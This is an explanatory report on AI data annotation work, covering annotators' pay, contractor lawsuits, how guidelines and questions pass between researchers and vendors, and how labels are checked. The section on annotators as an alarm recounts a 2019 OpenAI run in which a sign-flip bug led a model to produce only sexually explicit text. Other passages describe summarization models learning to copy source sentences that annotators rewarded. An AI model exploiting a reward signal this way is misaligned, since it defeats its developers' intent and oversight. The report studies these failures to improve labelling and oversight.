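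Other projects end for reasons that have more to do with cost. A graphic designer whom Dzieza calls Lindsay was one of about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor, at $21 an hour. In early November 2025 Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes", and removed the annotators from its Slack. Soon afterwards it invited them to a new project, which was the same job at $16 an hour. The new Slack had no team leads or help channels, and annotators could no longer message each other privately. Thousands of people filled the remaining channels with questions about how to start and whether they had to repeat their assessments.

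Annotators on DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform, may not learn that they have lost their jobs. They log in one day and find no tasks. One man, who had been training voice models to respond with suitable emotion, found that the support button had also stopped working, so if his labels had become worse, he had no way to find out how.

### What annotators earn

Annotators' reported pay ranges from below the minimum wage in some American states to $1,000 an hour. The low figures come mainly from workers, and the high ones from advertisements and the business press. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing were paying some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor's *Writing Expert*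 advertisement offered novelists, journalists and essayists rates between these extremes.

| Work | Hourly pay | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rating, AI training and similar jobs in the US | $15 (median) | April–July 2025 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Tagging Instagram videos through Mercor | $21, then $16 | November 2025 | Dzieza |
| Creative projects at Mercor | $60–80 | August 2026 | Mercor |
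| Accomplished writers at Mercor | $75–100 | July 2026 | Mercor |
| Some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors | Hundreds of dollars | November 2025 | Bloomberg |
| The best-paid specialists | $1,000 | February 2026 | Advisor Perspectives |

The rates in the upper half of the range are probably a poor guide to the typical annotator's income. The Star reported in August 2026 that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, or a little over two hours' work at $60 an hour. Either most of them work short hours or many earn far less than the advertised rates for writers. Some still earn well, such as a playwright who told Dzieza he was making $10,000 a month.

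Pay also tends to fall during a project. Katya's third project resembled her first, except that she had to find prompts the model failed on as well as write the rubrics. She had the same time per task and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly all the workers Dzieza spoke to said that demands had risen while time limits and pay had shrunk.

Unpaid time lowers the effective wage further. In the American survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. A person on the median wage of $15 an hour who works the median 29 paid hours earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting lower the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight lower it to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had done this calculation for themselves, and 73% of them believed they had earned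 less than the minimum wage for some period.

Many annotators also prepare for work without pay. More than half of the respondents received no pay for qualification tests, and 56% of independent contractors received none for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a similar situation in Europe, where a worker called John spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened. It adds that many remote workers get no pay for discussions with managers. These workers lose earnings when they stop to ask a manager what a guideline means.

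### What each way of paying rewards

Hourly pay should encourage care, because annotators are paid for the extra minutes they spend checking a source or rereading the guidelines. It also rewards slow work, so vendors set target times. If a vendor refuses to pay beyond the target, hourly pay becomes a fixed price per task. One worker at Telus, a large vendor whose raters work on Google products, gave the example of having five paid minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video. Several Telus workers reported a nominal wage of $14 an hour. At that rate, if the check takes ten minutes, the real wage is $7 an hour.

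Annotators paid per task earn more by working faster, as long as nobody objects to the result. Paying only for accepted tasks is meant to correct this, but it may not be enough. Suppose a task pays $30 if a reviewer accepts it. A careful annotator who spends an hour on each task and has 95% of them accepted earns an average of $28.50 an hour. A hasty annotator who spends half an hour on each and has 75% accepted earns $45 an hour. The hasty annotator earns more unless rejections also lead to less work later.

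If rejections do reduce the work annotators are offered later, annotators have a reason to choose the answer they expect a reviewer to accept. For example, a cardiologist comparing two answers might notice an error that a reviewer without medical training would miss. The cardiologist would then risk a rejection by choosing the better answer, and could avoid that risk by choosing the one that looks better to a layperson. This distortion would be difficult to detect because the annotator and the reviewer would agree.

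Paying annotators nothing for unfinished work can discourage them from searching for new weaknesses in a model. A former worker on Outlier, Scale's platform, described an adversarial testing project that gave annotators two hours to make a model fail. If they didn't manage it, the task expired and they earned nothing. Under those terms, it would make sense for an annotator to try a trick that had worked before, even though the lab would learn more from a weakness it didn't know about.

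Most of this is reasoning about incentives, though workers in the American survey did report some effects on their behaviour. More than 60% said they sometimes passed on or skipped tasks because the time limit was too short, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. Skipping a task may protect quality if the task goes to someone with enough time for it. To measure how pay affects accuracy, a vendor would have to give similar annotators the same tasks under different pay rules and compare their labels with known answers. Neither the survey nor Dzieza's interviews did this.

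### A survey of American data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, carried out the survey with the advocacy group TechEquity between April and July 2025. The union announced the results on September 30 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They also interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents, for about an hour on average.

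The respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale and Welocalize. Some were search raters or content moderators, whose work is quite different from writing rubrics for a frontier model. People with complaints were also more likely to see the questionnaire and fill it in. The percentages therefore can't be generalized to all annotators, but they show that the problems extend well beyond Mercor, which was one of the less common employers in the sample.

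Evaluation was the most obvious weakness. 50% of respondents said their employer's metrics for staying in good standing were somewhat unclear, 36% said they were very unclear, and 14% said they were completely clear. Some received no explanation when a reviewer rejected their work. "How can you improve if you don't know that?" one asked. A business specialist on Outlier said a reviewer who did not know the subject had marked their work down. Managers advised the specialist to raise their average by doing more good work, because appeals took too much effort.

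Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, said annotators sometimes could not get clarification until they were halfway through a task.

In the survey, 46% of respondents said they received tasks they were not adequately trained for at least several times a week, another 37% said at least once a month, and 13% said never. The survey's summary says that 87% regularly received such tasks, but this figure appears to count everyone who did not answer "never". It therefore groups people who get an unfamiliar task once a month with people who get one every day. When asked about the training itself, 36% called it ineffective, 49% moderately effective and 15% highly effective.

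Several interviewees attributed bad labels to poor instructions. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the AI responses they had to rate. A fact-checker in Florida had seen instructions revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. Annotators may be inclined to blame the guidelines, but they are also the people who find out where the guidelines fail.

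According to the survey, Google made its raters' lack of specialist knowledge a bigger problem in late 2024. It had previously encouraged raters to skip AI-generated content that required expertise they lacked, but it now instructed them to rate the parts they understood. A rater could then approve a fluent medical answer without being able to judge whether it was medically accurate.

### Lawsuits over employment status

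American annotators have sued over their status as contractors, mostly in California, which has some of the country's strictest rules on classifying platform workers. By March 2026 they had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, after similar suits against Surge and Scale. The plaintiffs mainly argue that the vendors misclassify them as independent contractors while exercising "extraordinary control" over them. If a court agreed, the workers could claim employee protections such as the minimum wage and overtime pay.

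Scale was settling its case as of March. The law firm Clarkson was suing Mercor and several other data platforms. The plaintiffs argue that annotation is a new kind of work that the company teaches people and that they can do only on its platform. One complaint, filed in December 2025, describes a man who accepted a Mercor project and then discovered he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. He risked losing access to the platform if he abandoned the project.

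Mercor's handling of the Instagram project may count against it in such disputes. The new rate of $16 was below the minimum wage in California and some other states, although minimum wage laws do not apply to genuine contractors. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states for the project, but that people already on it could continue at $16 if they wished.

Vendors may have a legal incentive to supervise annotators less, because fixed hours, compulsory meetings and detailed monitoring make a contractor look more like an employee. Thorough training and regular feedback might do the same, though they would probably improve the labels. A vendor could avoid this conflict by employing annotators, as Handshake does with some of its experts, but it would then have to pay them even when it had no orders.

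Winning in court might not give annotators much bargaining power. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, compares the vendors to Uber and Lyft a decade ago but thinks annotators are in some ways easier to replace than drivers. A ride-hailing company needs drivers in the city where it operates, but a vendor could recruit elsewhere if annotators in California got better terms.

### What workers value and what companies promise

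Many annotators want to keep the work and improve its terms. Respondents to the American survey liked working from home and choosing their hours, especially those with an illness, a disability or a family to look after. About a third reported having a disability. Some had made friends with online colleagues. In WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, the researcher Ter Hoeven describes a survey of more than 5,000 data workers on platforms in Europe. Many were highly educated but had limited access to the ordinary job market because of migration or caring duties. Axios reported that others are drawn to training AI because it may help them stay employable as AI spreads.

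Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That is a fair description of the contract, but it doesn't address annotators' complaints about shrinking time limits or the unpaid work some did to meet them. Workers who joined in Mercor's early days reported better pay than elsewhere and human supervisors who would answer questions. Former managers at data companies said vendors often start this way and let conditions get worse as they compete for large contracts.

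Labs can set conditions for the vendors they buy from. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic commits to working only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and follow safe workplace practices wherever they operate. Its procurement contracts include wellness standards for crowd workers. These standards could matter a great deal to safety testers, who may spend their days reading violent or abusive material. In the American survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support.

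The system card gives no minimum rate for annotators' pay and does not reproduce the wellness standards or explain how Anthropic checks that vendors follow them. Fairwork, a research project that assesses working conditions on digital platforms, has published more specific principles. They call for at least the local minimum and living wage, pay for all the time the work requires, paid leave, and a way to appeal decisions. Unpaid waiting and unexplained dismissals would plainly breach these principles, but the system card does not contain enough detail to tell whether they would also breach Anthropic's contracts.

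Annotators would have trouble enforcing a lab's standards. Anthropic, for example, has been a client of Mercor, but an annotator who knows the customer only as "the client" cannot tell whether Anthropic's standards apply to the project. Annotators who find out which lab they are working for must keep it secret, even from their colleagues.

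## How instructions, questions and corrections travel between researchers and annotators

Guidelines are seldom complete when annotators first receive them, because researchers write them before seeing most of the odd cases in the data. Annotators usually find those cases first. Someone then has to tell the researchers, and the researchers' decision has to reach everyone doing the task before too many more labels come in.

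### From an intention to an instruction

Social scientists had a routine for this long before chatbots, because they too relied on other people, often students, to sort texts into categories. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, treat much of the annotation for machine learning as the same kind of work. In this routine, researchers first define the categories and collect examples, particularly of borderline cases. They then train the labelers and discuss their answers with them. If this shows that the categories need changing, the researchers treat the first round as a pilot and revise the definitions before going on. Once the real work starts, labelers judge some of the same items separately so that the team can measure agreement. Afterwards they settle their differences by discussion or majority vote.

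A concept such as "helpful tone" has to become something an annotator can check. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) compares this to designing a measuring instrument. It draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had experience of annotation projects. The team defines the concept, builds the instrument (the guidelines and the form that annotators fill in), applies it to each item, and then checks whether the results are repeatable and measure the right thing. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, where annotators rated chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. The researchers split a helpful tone into two components, following the user's instructions and offering emotional support, so that annotators could look for each in turn.

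Before giving the task to annotators, the MENLO researchers piloted it themselves in Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian, which members of the team spoke. They rated how well the tone of each answer suited the local culture, but could not agree reliably. They then reworked the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and built an easier annotation tool. In those five languages, agreement on local tone rose from an average of 75% in the pilot to 84% in the final dataset.

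The percentages are high partly because two ratings counted as agreeing if they were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. People rating at random would agree 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs). Corrected for chance, agreement rose from about 0.48 to 0.67. That is still a clear improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the guidelines, since the prompts and the tool changed too. Agreement rose from 74% to 92% in both German and Hindi, but it fell from 79% to 71% in Italian, and finding out why would have required asking the Italian annotators.

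Researchers also decide the form of the task, and annotators may never learn that there was a decision to make. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where speakers constantly interrupt each other. If the same remark about a woman came up three times in one exchange, annotators could record it once or three times. The team had them judge longer passages and record it once, because this made them agree more often. As a result, the data no longer showed repetition, although a claim has more effect on listeners who hear it several times.

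Guidelines also have to be short enough to read. Each rule added to answer a question makes the document longer. Annotators on a strict time limit, like the television writer who stopped his timer while he read his instructions, may do that extra reading unpaid or skip it.

### One ambiguous case

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that outlines every object in an image or video that matches a short phrase. Annotators checked the outlines, which the researchers call masks, and drew the missing ones. This job differs from judging a chatbot's answers, but the researchers documented their dealings with annotators in some detail, including the question of whether the mask for "person" should include a backpack the person is wearing.

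If the guidelines don't answer this, one careful annotator will include the backpack and another will leave it out. A check of their agreement would show that they differ, but not why. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five reasons why a label may be wrong or disputed, each of which needs a different remedy. In image labelling they might look like this:

| Source of the problem | Example | Possible remedy |
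|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator outlines a dog when the phrase is "cat" | Feedback or retraining |
| Ambiguity | The guidelines do not mention backpacks | Clearer guidelines |
| Impossibility | The photo is too blurred to show where the object ends | Better data, or dropping the item |
| Subjectivity | Annotators have different ideas of a "cozy" room | Guidelines that define the word |
| Identity | An AI model supplies a label meant to record human taste | Different annotators |

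Managers often confuse annotators' errors with gaps in the guidelines. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which annotation managers treated all labels with low agreement as errors by the annotators, rejected the work and refused to pay for it. If the cause was a gap in the guidelines, the next group of annotators would run into it too. An annotator who can explain why they left out a backpack, for example, gives the manager a way to tell which it was.

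On the SAM 3 project, the vendor collected such questions in a spreadsheet, where Meta's researchers answered them. If the researchers had decided that the backpack was not part of the person, they would have added the rule to the guidelines, probably with an example. The vendor would then have trained its annotators on the new version and checked that they were following it. Including the principle behind the rule would have helped, since the next annotator might ask about a hat or a wheelchair. The researchers would also have had to decide whether to have earlier masks redone.

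Meta accepted that the question could have more than one good answer. For its most carefully labelled test set, three annotators worked independently on each image and phrase, and Meta kept all three versions. Annotators could also reject a phrase that was too vague to outline, such as "sunlight". If a manager at the vendor had made up a rule about backpacks to save time or improve the agreement rate, it would have removed disagreement that Meta wanted to record.

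### The channels compared

Delay matters because annotators usually keep working while they wait. *TukaBench* (2026), a project to test chatbot safety in African languages, reports that annotators took roughly four to six minutes to correct the translation of a prompt. At five minutes each, an annotator would finish 96 prompts in an eight-hour day. If one prompt in twenty raised the same unanswered question, the annotator would have guessed about 5 times after one day and 24 times after a five-day week. Across 100 annotators, that week would produce 2,400 doubtful labels, which would be hard to find later unless the annotators had marked them.

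The usual channels differ in who can use them and how many people see an answer. The times below are rough, since any channel is slow if no researcher is watching it.

| Channel | Who can speak | When an answer comes | Who gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chat | Everyone in the channel | Within minutes or hours | Members who see the message before it scrolls away |
| Office hours | Annotators who attend | At once, but only during the session | Those present, unless somebody takes notes |
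| Escalation log | Anyone with access to the log | Within hours or days | Anyone who looks it up |
| Question spreadsheet | Usually the vendor's staff | Within hours or days | The vendor, which has to pass it on |
| Weekly vendor meeting | The vendor's managers | Up to a week later | The managers, who have to pass it on |
| Comment box in the tool | Each annotator | Whenever somebody reads the comments | Often nobody, unless it leads to a new rule |

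TukaBench gave the annotators for each language a private Slack channel, where they could discuss ambiguous cases with the research team. The researchers copied common questions and answers into a shared document for that language, because an annotator who worked on a different day could easily have missed them in the channel. Annotators asked, for example, how to handle the names of foreigners whom few people in the region would know, and how to adapt prompts that referred to Western legal systems. An answer given for one language would reach the others only if a researcher passed it on, which was manageable with seven languages and fourteen annotators in all.

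A chat also makes it easy for annotators to influence each other. If someone posts a difficult item and everyone settles on an answer, their labels will agree without being independent, and the agreement rate will overstate how clear the guidelines are. Researchers can reduce this problem by discussing only the rule in the chat and leaving annotators to apply it on their own, or by waiting until the labels are in to discuss the item.

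Five graduate students in political science labelled contributions to French citizen consultations for *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026). After a third of the work, the researchers held a meeting with them to discuss contributions that two people had labelled very differently. Each student earned €300 at €25 an hour, so the meeting came after about four hours' work. Only four of the five attended, so someone had to tell the fifth what the others had decided.

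Early meetings catch misunderstandings before they affect much data. For *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), researchers met each annotator individually after the first five samples, or about two hours of work. They held two check-ins in the first week and one a week after that. Annotators also wrote down their reasons for each decision, so the researchers could spot misreadings that the annotators had not noticed and so would not have asked about.

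Answers given aloud are easily lost. In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one participant said that teams doing their own annotation may explain details in meetings without documenting them, and people then forget them. Working closely with annotators may make this worse, since a team that can always ask has less reason to write things down. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends both a website with the guidelines and a platform where annotators can talk to the rest of the team. It adds that the platform helps remote workers feel part of a real project.

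### Recent practice at Meta and Apple

SAM 3 is a well-documented case in which questions and corrections passed between researchers and annotators through a vendor. Meta's researchers met the vendor every week, kept up a chat thread with it and answered its questions in a spreadsheet. They also checked samples of finished work, so they did not rely entirely on the vendor to tell them what was going wrong. The vendor trained annotators for two days, and annotators could start real work only after its quality team or the researchers had approved their practice labels. The quality team then reviewed about 10% of the work on average and gave individual annotators feedback.

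According to Carion and colleagues, this reduced repeated errors and improved the vendor's own checks. They don't give error rates from before and after, so the size of the effect is unknown. The annotators worked on the project full time, which probably helped, because they were still there the following week to apply what they had learned. Weekly meetings could not have helped Katya on her first project at Mercor, because she worked on it for only two days.

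MENLO had two groups of annotators with different access to the researchers. A vendor supplied three annotators per language, and Meta hired an expert for each of 43 languages. The experts had two or three live question sessions a week, while the vendor's annotators had one. Both groups had an escalation log for difficult questions. The vendor's annotators first had to pass the vendor's own quizzes. Anyone who then scored below 80% on practice tests labelled in advance by the researchers had to retrain.

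The experts could also influence the task. After each assignment, they filled in a survey about their language and any patterns they had noticed in the model's answers, and they commented on the guidelines and prompts. Their labels then served as a standard for checking the vendor's. This is practical because researchers can talk regularly with 43 people more easily than with everyone on the project. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) similarly used feedback from internal annotators to improve the guidelines for outside ones. This approach works best if both groups find the same things confusing, but an expert who has discussed the guidelines several times a week with the people who wrote them may no longer notice what a newcomer would misread.

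Apple's researchers kept more distance from their annotators. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, October 2026) compares people and AI models as judges of translations in 70 language pairs. A vendor hired and trained the annotators, managed the project and controlled quality. It also built the annotation screen from the researchers' mock-up and received guidelines from them. The researchers discussed problems and the meaning of the guidelines directly with the vendor, but they describe no contact with the annotators.

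The human annotators in that study often disagreed. For nearly all the language pairs, their chance-corrected agreement was below 0.667, the minimum the researchers accept for even tentative conclusions. Agreement was also well below that level on an older public dataset that different people had labelled on another platform, so the vendor arrangement may not be the cause. It may simply be difficult to mark each error in a long translation and decide how serious it is. For rarer language pairs, the researchers suspect that the annotators lacked expertise or training. Talking to them might have shown which, because people who lack training tend to ask about the rules, while people who lack expertise tend to ask about the language.

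In Katya's Slack channel at Mercor, annotators could send questions only to the vendor's managers, not to researchers, and could not tell whether an answer came from "the client" or was the manager's own guess.

Instructions can change each time they pass through another company. One participant in the perception-system interviews described manufacturers that set requirements without necessarily sharing them with their suppliers: "By the time they reach annotators, the instructions are incomplete or altered." Others mentioned vendors that interpreted the same rule differently, so someone had to reconcile the labels afterwards. A researcher who sees only the finished labels may conclude that the annotators were careless when they had followed the instructions they were given.

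### Annotators as an alarm

Annotators may be the first people to see that a model in training has gone wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a case from an early OpenAI project. The researchers were training a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Annotators working through Scale AI trained the reward model by choosing the best of four continuations at a time. As in OpenAI's later projects, the reward included a penalty for moving too far from ordinary language:

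intended reward = r − βD

Here r is the reward model's score and βD is the penalty. While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula would have given −r + βD, which pays the model for drifting away from ordinary language and would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the model in effect trained on

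actual reward = −r − βD

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that annotators would rate as badly as possible. Annotators had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that, even when it was continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

In this situation, more accurate annotation makes the result worse, because the reversed reward steers the language model toward what annotators taught the reward model to penalize. The system for collecting labels also gave annotators no obvious way to object. It sent them a passage with four continuations and returned the number of the one they chose, from 0 to 3, even if all four were obscene.

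Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler stop a training run, just as Toyota assembly workers can stop the production line by pulling an Andon cord. This would help only if annotators saw the model's output while it was still training, as they did in the project's "online" experiments, where the system kept sending them new text and retraining the reward model on their answers. But the researchers found these experiments hard to manage. By the time they identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels could already have gone into the reward model, and they often noticed a fall in quality only after training was complete.

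They therefore planned to collect labels in batches, with training in between. This gives researchers time to check the labels before using them, but annotators no longer see what the model is doing during a run. A stop button could prevent the next round of training but not interrupt the current one, so somebody else, or an automatic check, would have to watch the model during each round.

Meta's recent projects gave annotators more limited ways to report problems. On SAM 3, they could reject individual jobs and flag harmful or offensive phrases. The MENLO experts could report a pattern in a model's answers in the survey after each task. These reports could lead a researcher to investigate, but a survey would probably have been too slow to save OpenAI's run that night.

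A button that stops training at once would cause needless stops on a large project. Suppose 500 annotators could each stop a run, and on any given day each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by mistake. The run would stop needlessly on 39% of days. Requiring two annotators to press the button would reduce this to 9%. Alternatively, the button could alert a researcher on call, who could look at the output before deciding whether to stop the run.

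Annotators would also need to know what normal output looks like. Someone hired to test a model's safety expects to see offensive text and may have prompted the model to produce it. The same text should alarm an annotator who is choosing cheerful continuations for a novel, but annotators who don't know the purpose of their task could reasonably assume that the client wanted it.

### What developers disclose about communication

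Readers often cannot tell from a published paper how researchers and annotators communicated. A 2024 review cited by Harvey and colleagues found that many papers did not describe their annotation process at all. Geiger and colleagues summarise an earlier study of papers that trained models on Twitter data. Among those that reported new human labels, about 75% gave some information about who the labellers were, 55% gave the number of labellers, and none reported what crowdworkers earned. Papers that omit the number of labellers are unlikely to report how quickly annotators got answers to their questions.

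System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have to cover much more than annotation. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, has only one paragraph on crowd workers. Meta's SAM 3 paper has a separate annotation card that answers more than twenty questions. Meta had less to keep secret here because it was releasing the model and its test data publicly, and a guideline about backpacks reveals little about its plans for future products.

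The questions on Meta's card follow CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 template for documenting how a dataset was created. One is which communication channels the annotation platform offered and how they influenced the labels. According to Meta's answer, the spreadsheet and the chat thread connected the researchers with the vendor, and the vendor's staff gave individual annotators their feedback. An answer that named only the tool would not show whether annotators could reach the researchers. TukaBench and Mercor both used Slack, but TukaBench's annotators could ask the researchers questions directly, while Katya could not do so at Mercor.

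More precisely, developers could report who could send questions to the person who wrote the guidelines and how long answers usually took. They could also report how often they changed the guidelines during the work and whether annotators redid the affected labels. They could take most of this from the logs and spreadsheets they already keep, without publishing the guidelines.

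## How labels are checked and how bad work gets through

A researcher who orders 50,000 preference comparisons will read only a few of them, so labs and vendors rely on several checks. Annotators may have to pass an entry test, answer questions the vendor already knows the answers to, and label some of the same items as their colleagues. Reviewers look at a sample of the finished work, and software turns the results into a score for each annotator. Nearly all of these checks compare one person's label with another's, so they can fail when the other person is wrong.

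### Entry tests

For OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues used a paid entry test to both train and screen new annotators, who all labeled the same set of summaries. After some comparisons, annotators immediately saw which summary the researchers had preferred and why, so they could correct misunderstandings before starting the real work. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

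Meena, Skubisz and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs*, describe a stricter pass mark for a project at Centific, the vendor they work for. Only candidates who scored at least 85% on a qualification test could do the main work. Annotators labelled personal information, such as names, passport numbers and bank details, in more than 40,000 texts from 13 locales.

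A short test with a high pass mark still lets many weak candidates through. Suppose candidates must answer 17 of 20 questions correctly to pass. Someone who normally gets 75% right has a 23% chance of passing, or 53% if the vendor allows three attempts. Of the candidates who normally get 90% right, 13% will fail at the first attempt. A longer test would separate the two groups better, but the vendor would have to pay for it or ask applicants to do more unpaid work.

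The test also shows only what one person could do on one day. An annotator who passes may later get tired, rush, or let someone else use the account. Unless the vendor checks identities again, it will treat the second person as having passed the test.

Applicants can get an unfair advantage on the test by studying project guidelines that a vendor has failed to secure. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found 85 of Scale's project documents that anyone with the link could open. They ran to thousands of pages and included instructions, training data and at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects. Outsiders could also have edited some of the files.

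### Gold items

A gold item is a task whose correct label the vendor already has. The vendor mixes gold items into the normal work to check whether annotators are still paying attention after the entry test. Gold items are good for detecting people who click at random, because a random clicker has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right on 20 two-way comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues describe how Scale checked labels for OpenAI in 2019. Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators and had them label a large number of items. Items on which several of them agreed became gold items, which Scale mixed in with the freelancers' regular items. Software kept an estimate of each freelancer's reliability and varied the share of gold items accordingly. Scale removed freelancers who did badly.

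Scale kept only gold items on which its trusted annotators agreed, so these were probably easier than the rest. A freelancer could do well on them and still label the hard cases badly. A vendor could add hard cases to the gold items by asking the researchers to label them. Scale did sometimes compare its labels with a small number made by the OpenAI researchers.

The gold items also became recognisable as training went on. They contained text from the original language model, while the real items contained text from later versions, which wrote differently. An annotator who noticed the difference could label the gold items carefully and rush through the rest. To prevent this, Scale would have had to keep making gold items from the latest version of the model, which is difficult when the model changes every few hours.

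In an earlier version of the task, annotators rated each text from 1 to 10. If most of the correct scores were 7 or 8, an annotator could pass by giving every text one of those scores. Honest annotators were also hard to compare, because one person's 6 might be another's 8. Having annotators choose the best of several texts avoided both problems.

Gold items cost money because somebody has to answer them and the lab cannot use the answers for training. Ziegler and colleagues report that, for a short training run, the labels used to find good annotators can easily outnumber the labels the researchers end up using. Scale did not show customers these details. A lab that doesn't see them can't learn which gold items most people got wrong, although it might use those items to find where its guidelines are unclear.

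### Overlapping assignments

A vendor can check work that has no known answer by giving the same item to several people. On the 2019 project, 5% of the questions each went to five different annotators. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. They used the results as a crude measure of quality and showed annotators where they had disagreed, to help them improve.

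Centific gave every production task to at least two annotators. It accepted the task if their agreement met a threshold, which was between 85% and 100% depending on the locale. Tasks with less than 85% agreement went to an expert reviewer, who chose the better submission and corrected it if necessary. Reviewers recorded whether the annotator had missed personal information, put it in the wrong category, or marked too much or too little of the text.

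Comparing two annotators' labels works well if they make different mistakes. If each misses one passport number in ten at random, both will miss the same one only 1% of the time. But if neither knows what a Polish tax number looks like, both will miss it every time, and the system will record that they agree. Annotators in this project's pilot had trouble with country-specific identifiers, and Centific used what it learned to revise the guidelines and training materials.

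Annotators can also take the same shortcut. On the 2019 project, OpenAI's summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and spotting one is much faster than checking a paraphrase. Some annotators probably rewarded copying for this reason, and Ziegler and colleagues write that they failed to detect it. Overlapping assignments would not have helped much, because two annotators who both reward copying will agree.

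### Reviewing a sample

An experienced reviewer may notice errors that two annotators share, but reviewing everything could cost as much as doing the work again. At Centific, reviewers examined all flagged cases in the pilot and 50–80% of the disagreements in the training phase. Once production began, they reviewed 10–15% of the data. Polish had 4,000 to 4,200 production tasks, so at least 3,400 of them went without expert review.

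When a vendor divides a review sample among individual annotators, each person's share is very small. Suppose a reviewer checks 12 items from someone who gets 10% wrong. The chance that all 12 are correct is 0.9¹², or 28%, so the reviewer has a 72% chance of seeing at least one error. The table shows this chance for other error rates and sample sizes.

| Items reviewed | Annotator gets 2% wrong | Annotator gets 10% wrong | Annotator gets 25% wrong |
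|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 76% |
| 12 | 22% | 72% | 97% |
| 30 | 45% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A manager learns little from finding one error in 12 items. An annotator who is wrong 2% of the time will fairly often make an error in a sample that small, so a manager who dismisses people after a single error will lose many good annotators. A reviewer needs to check dozens or hundreds of items to estimate someone's error rate with any precision.

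These figures also assume that the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who overlooks half of them has only a 46% chance of finding any in the sample of 12. A reviewer who knows less than the annotator may also mark correct work as wrong, as a business specialist on Scale's platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Meena and colleagues treat the reviewer's version as correct when they calculate annotators' accuracy, so their method cannot reveal reviewers' errors.

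A vendor can have reviewers check labels that annotators disagreed on, or a random sample of all labels. Reviewers find more errors per hour by checking disagreements, but the error rate there will be higher than in the rest of the data, and they will never see cases where both annotators made the same mistake. A random sample can include those cases and gives an estimate of the overall error rate, but reviewers will spend most of their time on correct labels.

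### Scores for each annotator

Centific's managers combined the results of these reviews in a dashboard with a quality score for each annotator. They used it to decide whom to retrain, remove or give more work. Annotators also had live question sessions, where those with low scores could find out what they were doing wrong.

Agreement scores are only fair if annotators get similar items. On the 2020 project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest. An annotator who gets mostly close calls will therefore score lower than an equally good colleague who gets obvious ones. Some annotators can choose their own items. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors rate answers to real ChatGPT conversations and can pick their tasks from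 a dashboard. If their scores depended on agreement, they could raise them by avoiding difficult conversations.

Project Lily's contractors have to summarise what the user wants before they rate the answers, which gives a reviewer something to check besides the rating. A wrong summary shows that the annotator misunderstood the request. If the summary is right but the rating looks odd, the annotator may have a good reason for it. By contrast, Scale's exposed documents tagged some contractors simply as high quality and others as cheating, which would be little help to anyone checking the judgement later.

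OpenAI's researchers used individual scores to filter labels without penalizing annotators. Some annotators used the ends of the nine-point confidence scale more freely than others, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each person: the confidence level above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time. They used only labels above these thresholds when deciding which reward model was best.

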